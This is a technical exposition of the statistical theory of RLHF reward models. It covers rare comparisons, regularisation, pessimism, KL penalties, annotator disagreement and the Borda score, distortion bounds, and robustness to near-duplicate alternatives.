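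Guarantees for neural networks are weaker. When the reward is a nonlinear function of the weights, the 2023 bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that does not vanish as N grows, and they leave its removal as an open problem. Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted choice probabilities of a suitable network converge to the true ones if training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss. Their error is again averaged over comparisons like those in the training data. The proven rate is also slow when response embeddings have many dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and a fairly smooth reward function (β = 2 and α = 1 in their notation), ten times as much data shrinks the main factor in the bound by about 1%. Real rewards may depend on far fewer dimensions, in which case this estimate is too pessimistic.

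### One comparison against a thousand

Zhu and colleagues' 2024 paper begins with a three-alternative example that fits the time metaphors. Suppose the river's true reward is 1 and the weaver's and pickpocket's are both 0. Annotators compare the river with the weaver 1,000 times and with the pickpocket once.

The river should beat either opponent 73% of the time. Its record against the weaver will be close to that, so the fitted gap between them will be close to 1. The pickpocket appears in only one comparison, against the river, and has a 27% chance of winning it. If it wins, its unpenalised reward goes to infinity, and a policy trained to maximise the fitted reward would write only about pickpockets, with a true reward of 0 instead of 1. If it loses, its reward goes to minus infinity, which is also badly wrong, but the river still has the highest fitted reward.

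Their Theorem 2.2 generalises this. For any number of comparisons N above 500, there is a problem with three alternatives and true rewards 1, 0 and 0 in which, with probability at least 0.09, the MLE's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by more than any given constant. A corollary shows that, with the same probability, the resulting policy's true reward is 1 below the best.

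In the construction, each comparison independently has a 1/N chance of being river against pickpocket. The chance of exactly one such comparison is about 37%, and 27% of that is about 10%, which is where the 0.09 comes from. There is another 37% chance that the pickpocket never appears.

Theorem 2.2 is compatible with consistency, which assumes that each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed as N grows. If the rare pair always makes up one comparison in a thousand, a million comparisons will include about a thousand of it, and the estimated gap will be accurate to about 0.07. In Theorem 2.2, N is fixed first and the rare pair's share is then set to 1/N, so that pair gets about one comparison however large N is. This is closer to reward modelling, where developers keep adding new responses and most of them appear in only one comparison.

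The problem gets worse with more alternatives. If ten responses with true reward 0 are each compared once with the river, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%. Maximising the fitted reward then selects a response that won by chance. A neural reward model that treats similar responses alike will not be this inaccurate on every new response, but it has the same problem with any kind of response that is rare and unlike the others.

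A held-out test set may not reveal the problem. Suppose training stops with the pickpocket's reward 20 above the river's. The average loss on river–pickpocket comparisons is then about 14.6 instead of 0.58. But if the test set has the same proportions as the training data, only one comparison in 1,001 is between the river and the pickpocket, so the average loss over the whole test set rises by only 0.014, and accuracy hardly changes.

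### The penalty replaces one error with another

A penalty makes the pickpocket's reward finite, and a large enough penalty restores the right order. In the count form, suppose the river won 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the weaver, and the pickpocket won its only comparison, which was against the river. For λ = 0.1, the pickpocket still scores 1.74 above the river. For λ above about 1.5, the river comes first despite the wrong label, because its good record against the weaver keeps its reward well above zero, while a single win raises the pickpocket's reward only a little.

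The same pull towards zero can push a good response down the ranking. Suppose x wins 70 of 100 comparisons with an opponent, y wins 4 of 5 with the same opponent, and annotators never compare x and y directly. Without a penalty, x's reward is 0.85 above the opponent's and y's is 1.39 above it, so y ranks first. In the count form with λ = 5, the rewards are about 0.31 for x, 0.15 for y and −0.46 for the opponent, so x ranks first even though y has the better win rate.

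Here are both examples at several values of λ:

| λ (count form) | River's reward minus pickpocket's, after the wrong label | x's reward minus y's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | −1.74 | −0.47 |
| 1 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Whether the second reversal is a mistake depends on the prior. If all win rates from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, four wins in five give a 58% chance that y's true win rate is above 70%, which slightly favours y. The order flips at λ ≈ 1.9, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 0.72 for each reward. Putting x first is sensible if true rewards usually vary less than that, but if they vary more, the penalty discards real information.

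For λ between 1.5 and 1.9, the fit ranks the river above the pickpocket and y above x, but nothing in either dataset would lead a developer to choose that range. Using the proportion form over the compared pairs doesn't help, because its ranking depends only on win rates. Whatever the value of λ, it keeps y above x but also puts the pickpocket above the river after the wrong label.

Early stopping behaves like an extreme version of the count form's penalty. Zhu and colleagues show that if all rewards start equal and training takes a single gradient step, the reward gap between two alternatives is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). In the 70-of-100 example, x has 40 net wins and y has 3, so x is far ahead. A response that won 550 of 1,000 comparisons would beat one that won all 50 of its own, by 100 net wins to 50. This protects against a single lucky win,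 but it also favours responses that appeared often.

### Acting on a cautious estimate

Another option is to keep the fit but change how the policy uses it. Pessimism means scoring each response by a low but plausible estimate of its reward, such as the fitted value minus a multiple of its standard error. If we measure rewards relative to the common opponent of x and y and subtract one standard error, x scores 0.85 − 0.22 = 0.63 and y scores 1.39 − 1.12 = 0.27, so a pessimistic policy prefers x.

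Pessimism acts like the penalty on good responses but differs on bad ones. Suppose x had won 30 of 100 and y only 1 of 5. By symmetry, the penalty with λ = 5 puts y above x, because y's few losses can't push it far below zero. Pessimism puts y further down, because its low estimate and its uncertainty both count against it.

Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove that the gap between a pessimistic policy and the best policy is at most their error bound multiplied by a coverage term. Coverage here means how well the data determine the reward of the best policy's responses relative to a reference point v. The data needn't cover bad responses well. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

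Their example of why this matters has four responses and two features that affect the reward. The first feature lowers the reward by 1 and the second raises it by 0.1. Response A has both features (reward −0.9), B has only the first (−1), C has neither (0) and D has only the second (0.1), so D is best. Annotators make N comparisons, one between B and C and the rest between A and B. B has a 27% chance of beating C. If it does, the MLE gives the first feature a positive weight, and the policy picks A or B. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 however large N is.

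Pessimism solves the problem if the reference point is C. D differs from C only in the second feature, which is measured by N − 1 comparisons, so D's score is reliable and slightly positive. A and B differ from C in the first feature, which is measured by only one comparison, so pessimism lowers their scores heavily.

The pessimistic policy's choice depends on the reference point. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data. Here that is B's, because B takes part in every comparison. Relative to B, A is the well-measured improvement, while C and D get the heavy deduction. With plenty of data, the policy would then choose A and lose 1.0 every time, even when the single comparison came out right. The theorem still holds, but its coverage term grows with the data, so the bound is no longer useful.

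The 2024 paper lists two conditions for pessimism to work with free rewards. The best alternative must appear in at least a fixed share of the comparisons, and the rewards must be bounded. The bound is essential because subtracting a finite amount from an infinite reward leaves it infinite. Zhu and colleagues simulated unbounded rewards with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 alternatives, and the pessimistic policy chose badly, much like the ordinary one. They used only one random seed, so the result is mostly an illustration.

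A neural reward model has no simple formula for its standard error, and good approximations take a lot of compute. DPO makes the problem harder because it has no separate reward model whose uncertainty one could measure. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists accounting for reward uncertainty without explicitly estimating the reward as a significant open challenge for the field.

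Pessimism also has a drawback that the theorems don't cover. It lowers the score of anything rare in the data, including answers that are rare only because the language model seldom writes them. A religious answer that a grieving user would prefer is penalised as much as a strange answer that nobody wants.

### The KL penalty as a form of caution

The KL penalty already makes RLHF somewhat cautious, because it keeps the policy near the reference model. If the pairs shown to annotators came from that model, responses that are rare in the data are also ones the model rarely writes. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues offered their analysis as a theoretical rationale for such penalties.

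*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the plain MLE needs no pessimism when the objective includes a KL penalty with weight β. The proof uses the formula for the best policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, that policy makes each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does. A response that the reference model almost never writes therefore stays fairly rare, even if its fitted reward is far too high. Getting within ε of the best value takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons, compared with 1/ε² for the usual objective without a KL penalty.

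For the Bradley-Terry model, the required number of comparisons includes the constant factor (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1), which is about 120 when β = 1 and about 80 billion when β = 0.1. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only when the KL penalty is strong. The guarantee also requires the fitted rewards to come from a finite set of candidates that includes the true reward function.

The 1,000-to-1 example shows the same dependence on β. Suppose the reference model writes about the river half of the time and about a pickpocket once in a thousand times, so the odds favour the river 500 to 1. After the wrong label, the fit with λ = 0.1 gives the pickpocket a reward 1.74 higher than the river's. With β = 1, training multiplies the pickpocket's odds by 5.7, and the river is still more likely by about 88 to 1. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 36 million, and the pickpocket becomes more likely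 by roughly 70,000 to 1.

Wu and colleagues tested their approach in simulations with six actions and 1/β = 1, where it did nearly as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertainty. Those simulations collected new comparisons as they ran, so they don't test the claim about a fixed dataset. They also used the strong penalty for which the theory is most favourable.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports a related theorem about DPO. Methods that train directly on a fixed set of comparisons need data covering all possible responses, while reinforcement learning against a reward model needs only partial coverage. The survey's explanation is that reinforcement learning generates its own responses and can explore. But those responses have no new human labels, so they can't correct a wrong reward. They are more obviously useful for measuring the KL divergence on what the policy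 writes.

### Smoothing the labels

The 2024 paper's remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. A comparison starts with the label 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. After each pass through the data, the method replaces the label with a weighted average of its old value and the model's current prediction, which had a weight of 0.7 in the language-model experiments. If the model predicts a win with probability 0.5, a label of 1 becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If it predicts a win with probability 0.9, the label only falls to 0.93.

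The method updates both rewards and labels, and the number of comparisons for a pair determines which changes faster. When a pair has many comparisons, each pass changes the reward gap a lot, so the gap reaches the observed log-odds before the labels have changed much. With only one comparison, the gap hardly changes, the model keeps predicting a probability near a half, and the label drifts to a half. The pair then stops affecting the rewards, and its gap stays near zero. In the 1,000-to-1 example, the river's reward would end up about 1 above the weaver's and roughly level with the pickpocket's, whichever way the single label went.

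Iterative data smoothing works only if training stops at the right time, though the useful window may be much wider than in ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 describes one pair in isolation. The only fixed point is a reward gap of zero and a label of one half, for common pairs as well as rare ones, so the method would lose all the learned preferences if training ran long enough. The theorem's guarantee covers the period after the rewards of well-compared pairs have settled and before their labels have moved far.

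The experiments are encouraging but limited. Zhu and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose rewards they treated as the true ones, and sampled each label from the resulting Bradley-Terry probability. They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with smoothing kept falling until it levelled off. They also trained a small language model against each kind of reward model. The true reward declined within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one.

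Their labels satisfied the Bradley-Terry model by construction, so the comparison is a fair test of the case this section assumes, but not of human data. They measured average loss and average reward, which don't show whether the gain came from rarely compared responses. Averaging labels with predictions can also help by reducing noise for all responses. At the end of each epoch, they used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint and returned to it, which would hide any tendency to forget.

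### Collecting the missing comparisons

Unlike these methods, more labels can show whether the pickpocket metaphor is any good, and often a few are enough. In the 1,000-to-1 example, ten further comparisons of river with pickpocket add 1% to the size of the dataset and reduce the chance that the pickpocket comes out ahead from 27% to about 5%. Ten more comparisons of river with weaver would make no important difference.

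Based on the 2023 error bound, Zhu and colleagues propose comparing the two responses whose feature difference v the existing data cover worst, meaning the pair with the largest vᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹v. Without limits, this rule would use labels on responses that no sensible policy would write, but a developer mostly needs accurate rewards for responses that the next policy is likely to produce.

Sampling from the current policy automatically concentrates labels on the responses that policy tends to produce. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that, in each round, draws new pairs from the latest policy, has them labelled and trains again. In the paper, the sampling policy covers a target policy with factor C if the features vary at least 1/C times as much, in every direction, under the sampling policy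 as under the target. A C of 1 is ideal, and in the worst case C grows exponentially with the distance between the two policies' weights.

With a fixed dataset from the starting policy, they show that in the worst case any method needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² to bring the error in the policy's weights down to ε. Every further gain in accuracy therefore takes C times as many comparisons as it would with well-chosen data. In the on-policy version, the first round needs about C comparisons to bring the policy nearer the target. The second round then samples from a policy with better coverage, so its comparisons are more informative, and the same happens in later rounds. In total, the number of comparisons attributed to coverage is proportional to C log(1/ε). Because labels are noisy, any method still needs on the order of 1/ε² of them when ε is small, but this number is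 no longer multiplied by C.

Kim and colleagues also show that mixing on-policy samples with a carefully designed set of pairs removes the dependence on C and lets training converge in two rounds. In their experiments on language models, on-policy DPO beat the version trained on fixed data and improved steadily from round to round.

The theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that the features can express the target policy, and that someone can label a new batch after every update. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge, but Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on one AI judge's labels can lead to overfitting. The first round is also a bottleneck. If the starting policy almost never writes a good kind of response, the first batch will probably contain none, and the early updates will have no data that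 favours it.

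## When annotators disagree, the result depends on what was sampled

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, and more data won't make them agree. If annotators have different reward functions, usually no single set of rewards reproduces the population's choices, even if every individual follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The fitted rewards are then a compromise that depends on which pairs the annotators saw.

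### Why a mixture of annotators breaks the model

Suppose two equal groups of annotators each follow the Bradley-Terry model. The first group prefers the river metaphor to the weaver at four to one and the weaver to the pickpocket at four to one, so it prefers the river to the pickpocket at sixteen to one. The second group has no preference and picks at random. Across the whole population, the river beats the weaver 65% of the time (the average of 80% and 50%), as does the weaver against the pickpocket, and the river beats the pickpocket 72% of the time.

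No single Bradley-Terry model gives these three win rates. A win rate of 65% means odds of 1.86 to 1, and odds multiply under the model, so the river should beat the pickpocket at 3.45 to 1, or 78% of the time. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that one Bradley-Terry model generally cannot represent a mixture of such models. One exception is when there are only two alternatives, because a single reward gap can match any win rate.

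With unlimited comparisons, the fit minimises

Σ s(x,y) · KL(true win rate ‖ predicted win rate),

where s(x,y) is again each pair's share of the comparisons. The KL divergence here treats each comparison as a coin toss, and it is zero only if the prediction for that pair is exactly right. If no rewards make every term zero, the fit accepts larger errors on pairs with small shares to reduce the errors on pairs with large ones. For the half-indifferent population, this gives:

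| | River beats weaver | Weaver beats pickpocket | River beats pickpocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 65% | 65% | 72% |
| Fit, all pairs equally common | 63% | 63% | 74% |
| Fit, almost no river–pickpocket comparisons | 65% | 65% | 78% |
| Fit, almost no weaver–pickpocket comparisons | 65% | 58% | 72% |

The three metaphors are in the same order in every row, but the reward gap between the river and the pickpocket is 1.24 in the third row and 0.95 in the fourth. At β = 0.1, that difference of 0.29 changes the trained policy's odds of producing the river rather than the pickpocket by a factor of 18.

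### Why the rewards follow the Borda score

Suppose the developer draws both alternatives in each comparison independently from a sampling distribution q, and every alternative has its own free reward. Out of N comparisons, about 2N · q(x) · q(y) will be between x and y. In the count form, a fixed penalty becomes negligible as N grows, so the first-order condition for x is

2N · q(x) · Σ q(y) · [p(x,y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))] = 0,

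where p(x,y) is now the population's true win rate. The factor 2N · q(x) is the same for every opponent, so we can divide by it. We can also include y = x in the sum, because both probabilities are then one half. This leaves

Σ q(y) · p(x,y) = Σ q(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is the Borda score of x, the probability that it beats an opponent drawn from q. The right side is F(r(x)), where F(t) = Σ q(y) · σ(t − r(y)). F is the same for every alternative and increases with t because σ does. So an alternative with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward.

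The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's 1929 work. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford, but all of them assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley-Terry model. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF, where it describes the fit when annotators disagree.

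With finite data, the penalty adds λ · r(x) / (2N · q(x)) to the right side of the equation, so the rewards can rank responses differently from the Borda scores. In one case, a response that won 70 of 100 comparisons received a higher reward than one that won four of five.

Shirali and colleagues show that DPO follows the Borda score too. In both methods, training multiplies the probability of the response with the highest Borda score by the largest factor. That response may still not become the most likely one if the reference model rarely generates it.

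### When sampling can reverse the order

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the rewards depend on q unless the population as a whole follows a Bradley-Terry model. If the best fit for some q gives the wrong preference probability for any pair, then some other distribution over the same responses has a best fit with different rewards.

The proof uses the Borda equation, which requires the best fit to predict x's average result correctly. Suppose the fit is wrong about how often x beats y, and the sample is then changed by raising y's share and halving the share of everything else. The old rewards predicted x's average correctly but its result against y incorrectly, so they get the average wrong once y has more weight. The new best fit must therefore have different rewards. The theorem is that the gap between x and y changes, but the proof only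 shows that some gap involving x does.

A change in the gaps need not change the order. To see when it does, subtract one Borda score from the other:

Borda(x) − Borda(y) = Σ q(z) · [p(x,z) − p(y,z)].

This is a weighted average, over all opponents z, of how much better x does than y. If x does better against every opponent, x ranks above y whatever q is. If x does better against some opponents and y does better against others, either can rank higher, depending on q. When every annotator gives x a higher reward than y, x does better against every opponent, so unbalanced sampling cannot reverse a unanimous preference in this setting.

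The order is easiest to change when the majority preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom ranks three responses consistently. Applied to the metaphors, one person ranks them river, weaver, pickpocket, another weaver, pickpocket, river, and the third pickpocket, river, weaver. The river then beats the weaver, the weaver beats the pickpocket, and the pickpocket beats the river, each with probability two thirds. If q is uniform, all three metaphors have a Borda score of one half. If half of the sampled responses are weavers and the rest are split evenly, the river's score is 54%, the weaver's 50% and the pickpocket's 46%. A developer could put any of the three first by oversampling the metaphor it usually beats.

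### A reversal with unlimited data

Reversals don't require a cycle. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common groups of annotators who give three responses these rewards:

| | First response | Second response | Third response | 
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The first two responses have equal shares of the sample. When the third response's share rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the first response replaces the second as the one with the highest fitted reward. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, so it doesn't depend on sampling error.

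The second response beats the first 50.2% of the time, so it ranks higher when the sample contains few other responses. But the first response beats the third 57.5% of the time, while the second beats the third only 52.0% of the time, so the first gains on the second as the third appears more often. The first overtakes the second when the third response's share of the sample reaches about 0.037.

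The second response has the higher average reward, but the win rates barely show this because choice probabilities level off at large gaps. Group A prefers the first response by 5 units of reward, which gives a win rate of 99.3%, and Group B prefers the second by 6, which gives 99.8%. If annotators were noisier, so that each gap had half as much effect on their choices, fewer of the probabilities would be close to 0 or 1. Shirali and colleagues find that with even sampling, this extra noise is enough to rank the second response first, even though nobody's rewards have changed.

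The example proves that a reversal is possible, but the effect is tiny. The fitted gap favours the second response by about 0.004 when the third has a share of 0.02, and the first by about 0.0006 when the third has a share of 0.04. Measuring a gap of 0.004 with a standard error of 0.002 would take about a million comparisons between the first two responses. Even at β = 0.1, a gap of 0.004 changes the policy's odds by only about 4%.

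Larger changes in the sample have larger effects. If all three responses have equal shares, the first response leads by about 0.07, which nearly doubles its odds against the second at β = 0.1. If the third response makes up almost all of the sample, the lead is 0.22, and the odds rise by a factor of about nine. Shirali and colleagues also report a reversal in Pew Research Center survey data.

### Pairs that are not independent draws

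The Borda result depends on every alternative facing the same mix of opponents. Rankings satisfy this condition if the developer draws K responses independently from q and an annotator ranks them all, because any two of the responses are still independent draws. The recipe that pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one violates the condition, as does the Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often as results come in.

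With data like these, the fit still matches each alternative's total number of wins, but each total comes from a different mix of opponents. The function F therefore differs between alternatives, and a higher win rate no longer guarantees a higher reward. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, this is correct, because beating strong opponents should earn more credit. When annotators disagree, the adjustment for opponent strength relies on predictions that may be badly wrong.

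In the cycle, suppose nearly all comparisons are between river and weaver or weaver and pickpocket. The river's reward is then ln 2 above the weaver's, and the weaver's is ln 2 above the pickpocket's. The model therefore predicts that the river beats the pickpocket 80% of the time, but it actually loses two times in three. If a different pair were the one rarely compared, a different metaphor would rank first. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the Borda score isn't defined without a single distribution q, and they see no obvious way to extend the result.

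### Why more data cannot recover the average reward

Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover the average reward of every population, even with unlimited data. Their Theorem 2.2 uses two populations that make the same choices but have different average rewards.

In the first population, everyone prefers the river to the weaver at odds of two to one, so the average reward gap is ln 2, or 0.69. In the second, half of the people prefer the river at 1,000 to one and the other half prefer the weaver at about two to one. The river wins two-thirds of the comparisons here too, since the average of 99.9% and 33.4% is 66.7%, but the average reward gap is 3.1.

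Both populations produce the same data, so any algorithm must return the same gap for both, and that gap will be wrong by at least 1.2 for one of them. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit returns 0.69 for both. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number, and adjusting the other half's preference slightly to keep the win rate at two-thirds, can make the minimum error arbitrarily large.

The data may not even show which response has the higher average reward. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the river at odds of 20 to one and the other 30% prefer the weaver at 100,000 to one. Annotators still choose the river two-thirds of the time, but the weaver's average reward is 1.4 higher. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises whenever the probability of choosing a response isn't a linear function of the reward gap.

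Procaccia and colleagues' proof covers two alternatives and assumes that comparisons are anonymous. They note that earlier work on mixtures of ranking models shows how to identify the groups when there are enough alternatives. Several labels from the same person would also show which preferences go together, but reward models normally discard the record of who gave each label.

Whether average reward is the right target is also debatable. Shirali and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that choices determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group, for example, isn't well defined, because adding 100 to one group's rewards could change which group is worst off without changing anyone's choices. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem, and equal weight per person is the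 natural choice.

But the average has its own problem, because these rewards are measured in log-odds. Someone who picks the river with odds of 1,000 to one counts about ten times as much as someone who picks the weaver with odds of two to one. The first person may care ten times as much, or may just choose more consistently.

### How much welfare the fit can lose

An algorithm that can't recover average rewards might still find a response that is nearly as good on average as the best one. Gölz and colleagues study how much worse its results can be. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that a user picks x over y with probability σ(η · (u(x) − u(y))). A larger η means more consistent choices. They write β for this parameter, but this report uses β for the weight of the KL penalty. An algorithm's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy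 could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the algorithm produces. It is measured in the worst case over all populations, with unlimited data, and the best possible value is 1.

Some loss of average utility is unavoidable. Suppose η = 4.6, so that a user picks their worst possible response over their best possible one 1% of the time. Suppose also that 19% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 81% give the special response 0 and all others 0.1. The small group's strong preference offsets the large group's weak one, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but the comparisons don't distinguish it. Adding more ordinary responses only makes a random guess less likely to pick the special one.

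Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no algorithm can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½),

which is 2.34 for η = 4.6 and close to η/2 when η is large. The numerator is how steeply a user's choice probability rises when the utilities are nearly equal, and the denominator is its average slope over the whole range from 0 to 1. Their ratio is the most by which many weak preferences can outweigh a few strong ones.

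For reward-based methods with no KL constraint, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then at most D², or 5.5 for η = 4.6. If one response beats another at least half of the time, its average utility is at least 1/D of the other's. They compare the Borda winner with the best response through the sampled opponents instead of directly, so the factor of D enters the bound twice. The bound holds for every q, provided the pairs are independent draws. Unbalanced sampling can therefore change which response wins, but it can't make the distortion arbitrarily large in this setting. They also show that the worst-case distortion is at least about η when η is large, roughly twice the unavoidable distortion.

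A KL constraint can make things much worse, because it may prevent the policy from moving to the response with the highest reward, leaving only the others. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses, and the following is a milder version with η = 4.6. Suppose 90% of users give the river a utility of 1, the weaver 0.22 and the pickpocket 0, while the other 10% give the pickpocket 1 and the other two 0. The weaver's average utility is 0.20, about twice the pickpocket's 0.10, and it wins 66% of direct comparisons between the two.

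Against the river, however, the pickpocket wins 10.8% of the time, because the minority strongly prefers it, while the weaver wins 7.4%. If the river makes up 85% of the sample and the other two share the rest equally, the comparisons with the river determine the order, so the fit gives the pickpocket a higher reward than the weaver.

That does no harm if the policy can write about rivers, which have the highest reward. But suppose the reference model almost never does, perhaps because the comparison data came from a different model. With a tight KL constraint, the policy can only shift probability between the weaver and the pickpocket, and it shifts towards the pickpocket. The loss grows as the minority shrinks and the river becomes more dominant. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with η.

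If the pairs are not independent draws, the distortion can be arbitrarily large for any η. Gölz and colleagues find this concerning for the Chatbot Arena because its sampling is uneven. Their theorem shows that some sampling schemes are this harmful, but not that the Arena's is one of them. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy on win rates without fitting rewards first, limits distortion to the unavoidable D in all these settings.

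The result for KL-constrained training looks less alarming in light of a later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, in which Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the reference model. For RLHF with clipped rewards, they find that the distortion in a representative case is of the order of η · B, up to logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the reference model. If the river makes up 85% of the sample but the reference model writes about it 1% of the time, B is at least ln 85, about 4.4. With no mismatch, the distortion is of the order of η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

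This is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons between responses from the model they are about to train, but less so for those who reuse a public dataset of responses written by other models.

### In defence of the Borda score

It may be unfair to criticise a method for failing to find an average reward that no method could find. But a method can learn the Borda score from the data. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, go further and argue that win rate is the only evaluation of a language model that preference data alone can justify.

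They set two requirements for an evaluation. For a fixed prompt, model response and opponent, it must increase with the probability that people prefer the model's response. It must also average over prompts, responses and opponents according to how often each occurs. They prove that only a win rate against a stated distribution of opponents meets both, although one may first apply any increasing function to each pair's win probability. The Borda score is the simplest case, with a single response and opponents drawn from q.

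On this view, the score's dependence on q is not a defect, because how good a response is depends on what it is compared with. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that under the Bradley-Terry model the same policy is best against every distribution of opponents, so the choice of distribution matters only when that model does not hold.

A policy that maximises fitted rewards doesn't always maximise the win rate. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and have rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2. Suppose the policy must write the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing those two gives an average reward of 0.73, while always writing the third gives 0.69. But the third response beats the mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons. Both margins are small, and the rankings differ because a large reward gap adds much more to the average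 reward than to the win rate.

Another argument for the Borda score is that it favours responses that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues say it selects a compromise that no group strongly objects to and ranks polarising responses lower. The usual criticism is that it rewards blandness.

Shirali and colleagues' example about summary length supports both descriptions. It has three groups of annotators of equal size. The first gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. With even sampling, medium summaries have the highest Borda score, although their average reward is 1 and the average for both short and long summaries is 1.33. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. But two of the three groups prefer medium to short,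 and two prefer medium to long. Medium is also the only length that gives nobody a reward of 0, so a developer who cares about avoiding bad answers might well choose it. Medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with each alternative, so the data don't strongly support either description.

These are good arguments for a Borda score when someone has chosen q for a reason. If the question is whether users will prefer the new model's answers to the current model's, q should be the current model's distribution of responses. If the aim is to beat a competitor's model, q should be that model's distribution. Zhang and Ranganath treat the distributions of competing responses as something the user specifies.

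In practice, q is usually a by-product of data collection. No one would set out to measure a win rate against a mixture of 65 models, one of which appears under every prompt. Shirali and colleagues point out that the way the data were collected affects the policy that training produces, even though it has no bearing on which policy is best for users.

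## Near-duplicate alternatives

Adding a near-duplicate of a response already in a dataset can change the mix of opponents that other responses are compared against, even if the sampling method stays the same. The near-duplicate adds almost no information about what people want, but if annotators disagree, it can change which response gets the highest reward. The same problem occurs in elections, where voting theorists call near-duplicate candidates clones.

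### Clones in elections

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with a school election. When Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend Charlotte as well. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. Without Charlotte, Michelle would probably have won easily.

Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outside candidate between two members of the group or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if deleting one clone never changes whether a member of the group wins or whether any particular outside candidate wins.

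Cloning an alternative can also help it or its clone win. In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) imagine a website that asks consumers to vote for their two favourite cameras. If 60% rank Sony first, Nikon second and Kodak third, and 40% have the reverse order, everyone votes for Nikon and it wins. If Sony enters two similar models, its supporters vote for both, and a Sony model wins with votes from 60% of consumers.

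Under the Borda rule, a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Suppose every voter ranks a new candidate immediately below x. Voters who prefer x to y now give an extra point only to x, while voters who prefer y to x give one to both. So x's score rises relative to y's, even though no voter has changed how they rank the two. Since the Bradley-Terry fit with free rewards also ranks alternatives by Borda score, it is likely to have a similar weakness.

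### A definition for reward models

Tideman calls two candidates clones if no voter ranks another candidate between them, even if every voter much prefers one to the other. Pairwise comparison data don't contain full rankings, so applying this idea to reward models requires another way to identify duplicates.

Procaccia and colleagues describe each alternative by a vector of features, such as a text embedding, and measure the distance between vectors. They assume that each annotator's rewards for any two alternatives differ by at most K times the distance between their vectors. If two alternatives are close enough, every annotator values them almost equally, so they are approximate clones.

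A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of alternatives M and every δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. Whenever someone adds a new alternative x′ within ε of some x in M,

- the new rewards of x and x′ differ by at most δ, and
- the reward of every alternative in M changes by at most δ.

The tolerance ε may depend on M as well as on δ, because closeness is relative. If M already contains many responses 0.01 apart, a new response at that distance may be a distinct alternative, and the definition allows a smaller ε for such a set. Halpern and colleagues state a stronger version in their survey, in which a single ε must work for every set of alternatives. A method that fails the original definition also fails theirs, but a method proven robust under the original may not be robust under theirs.

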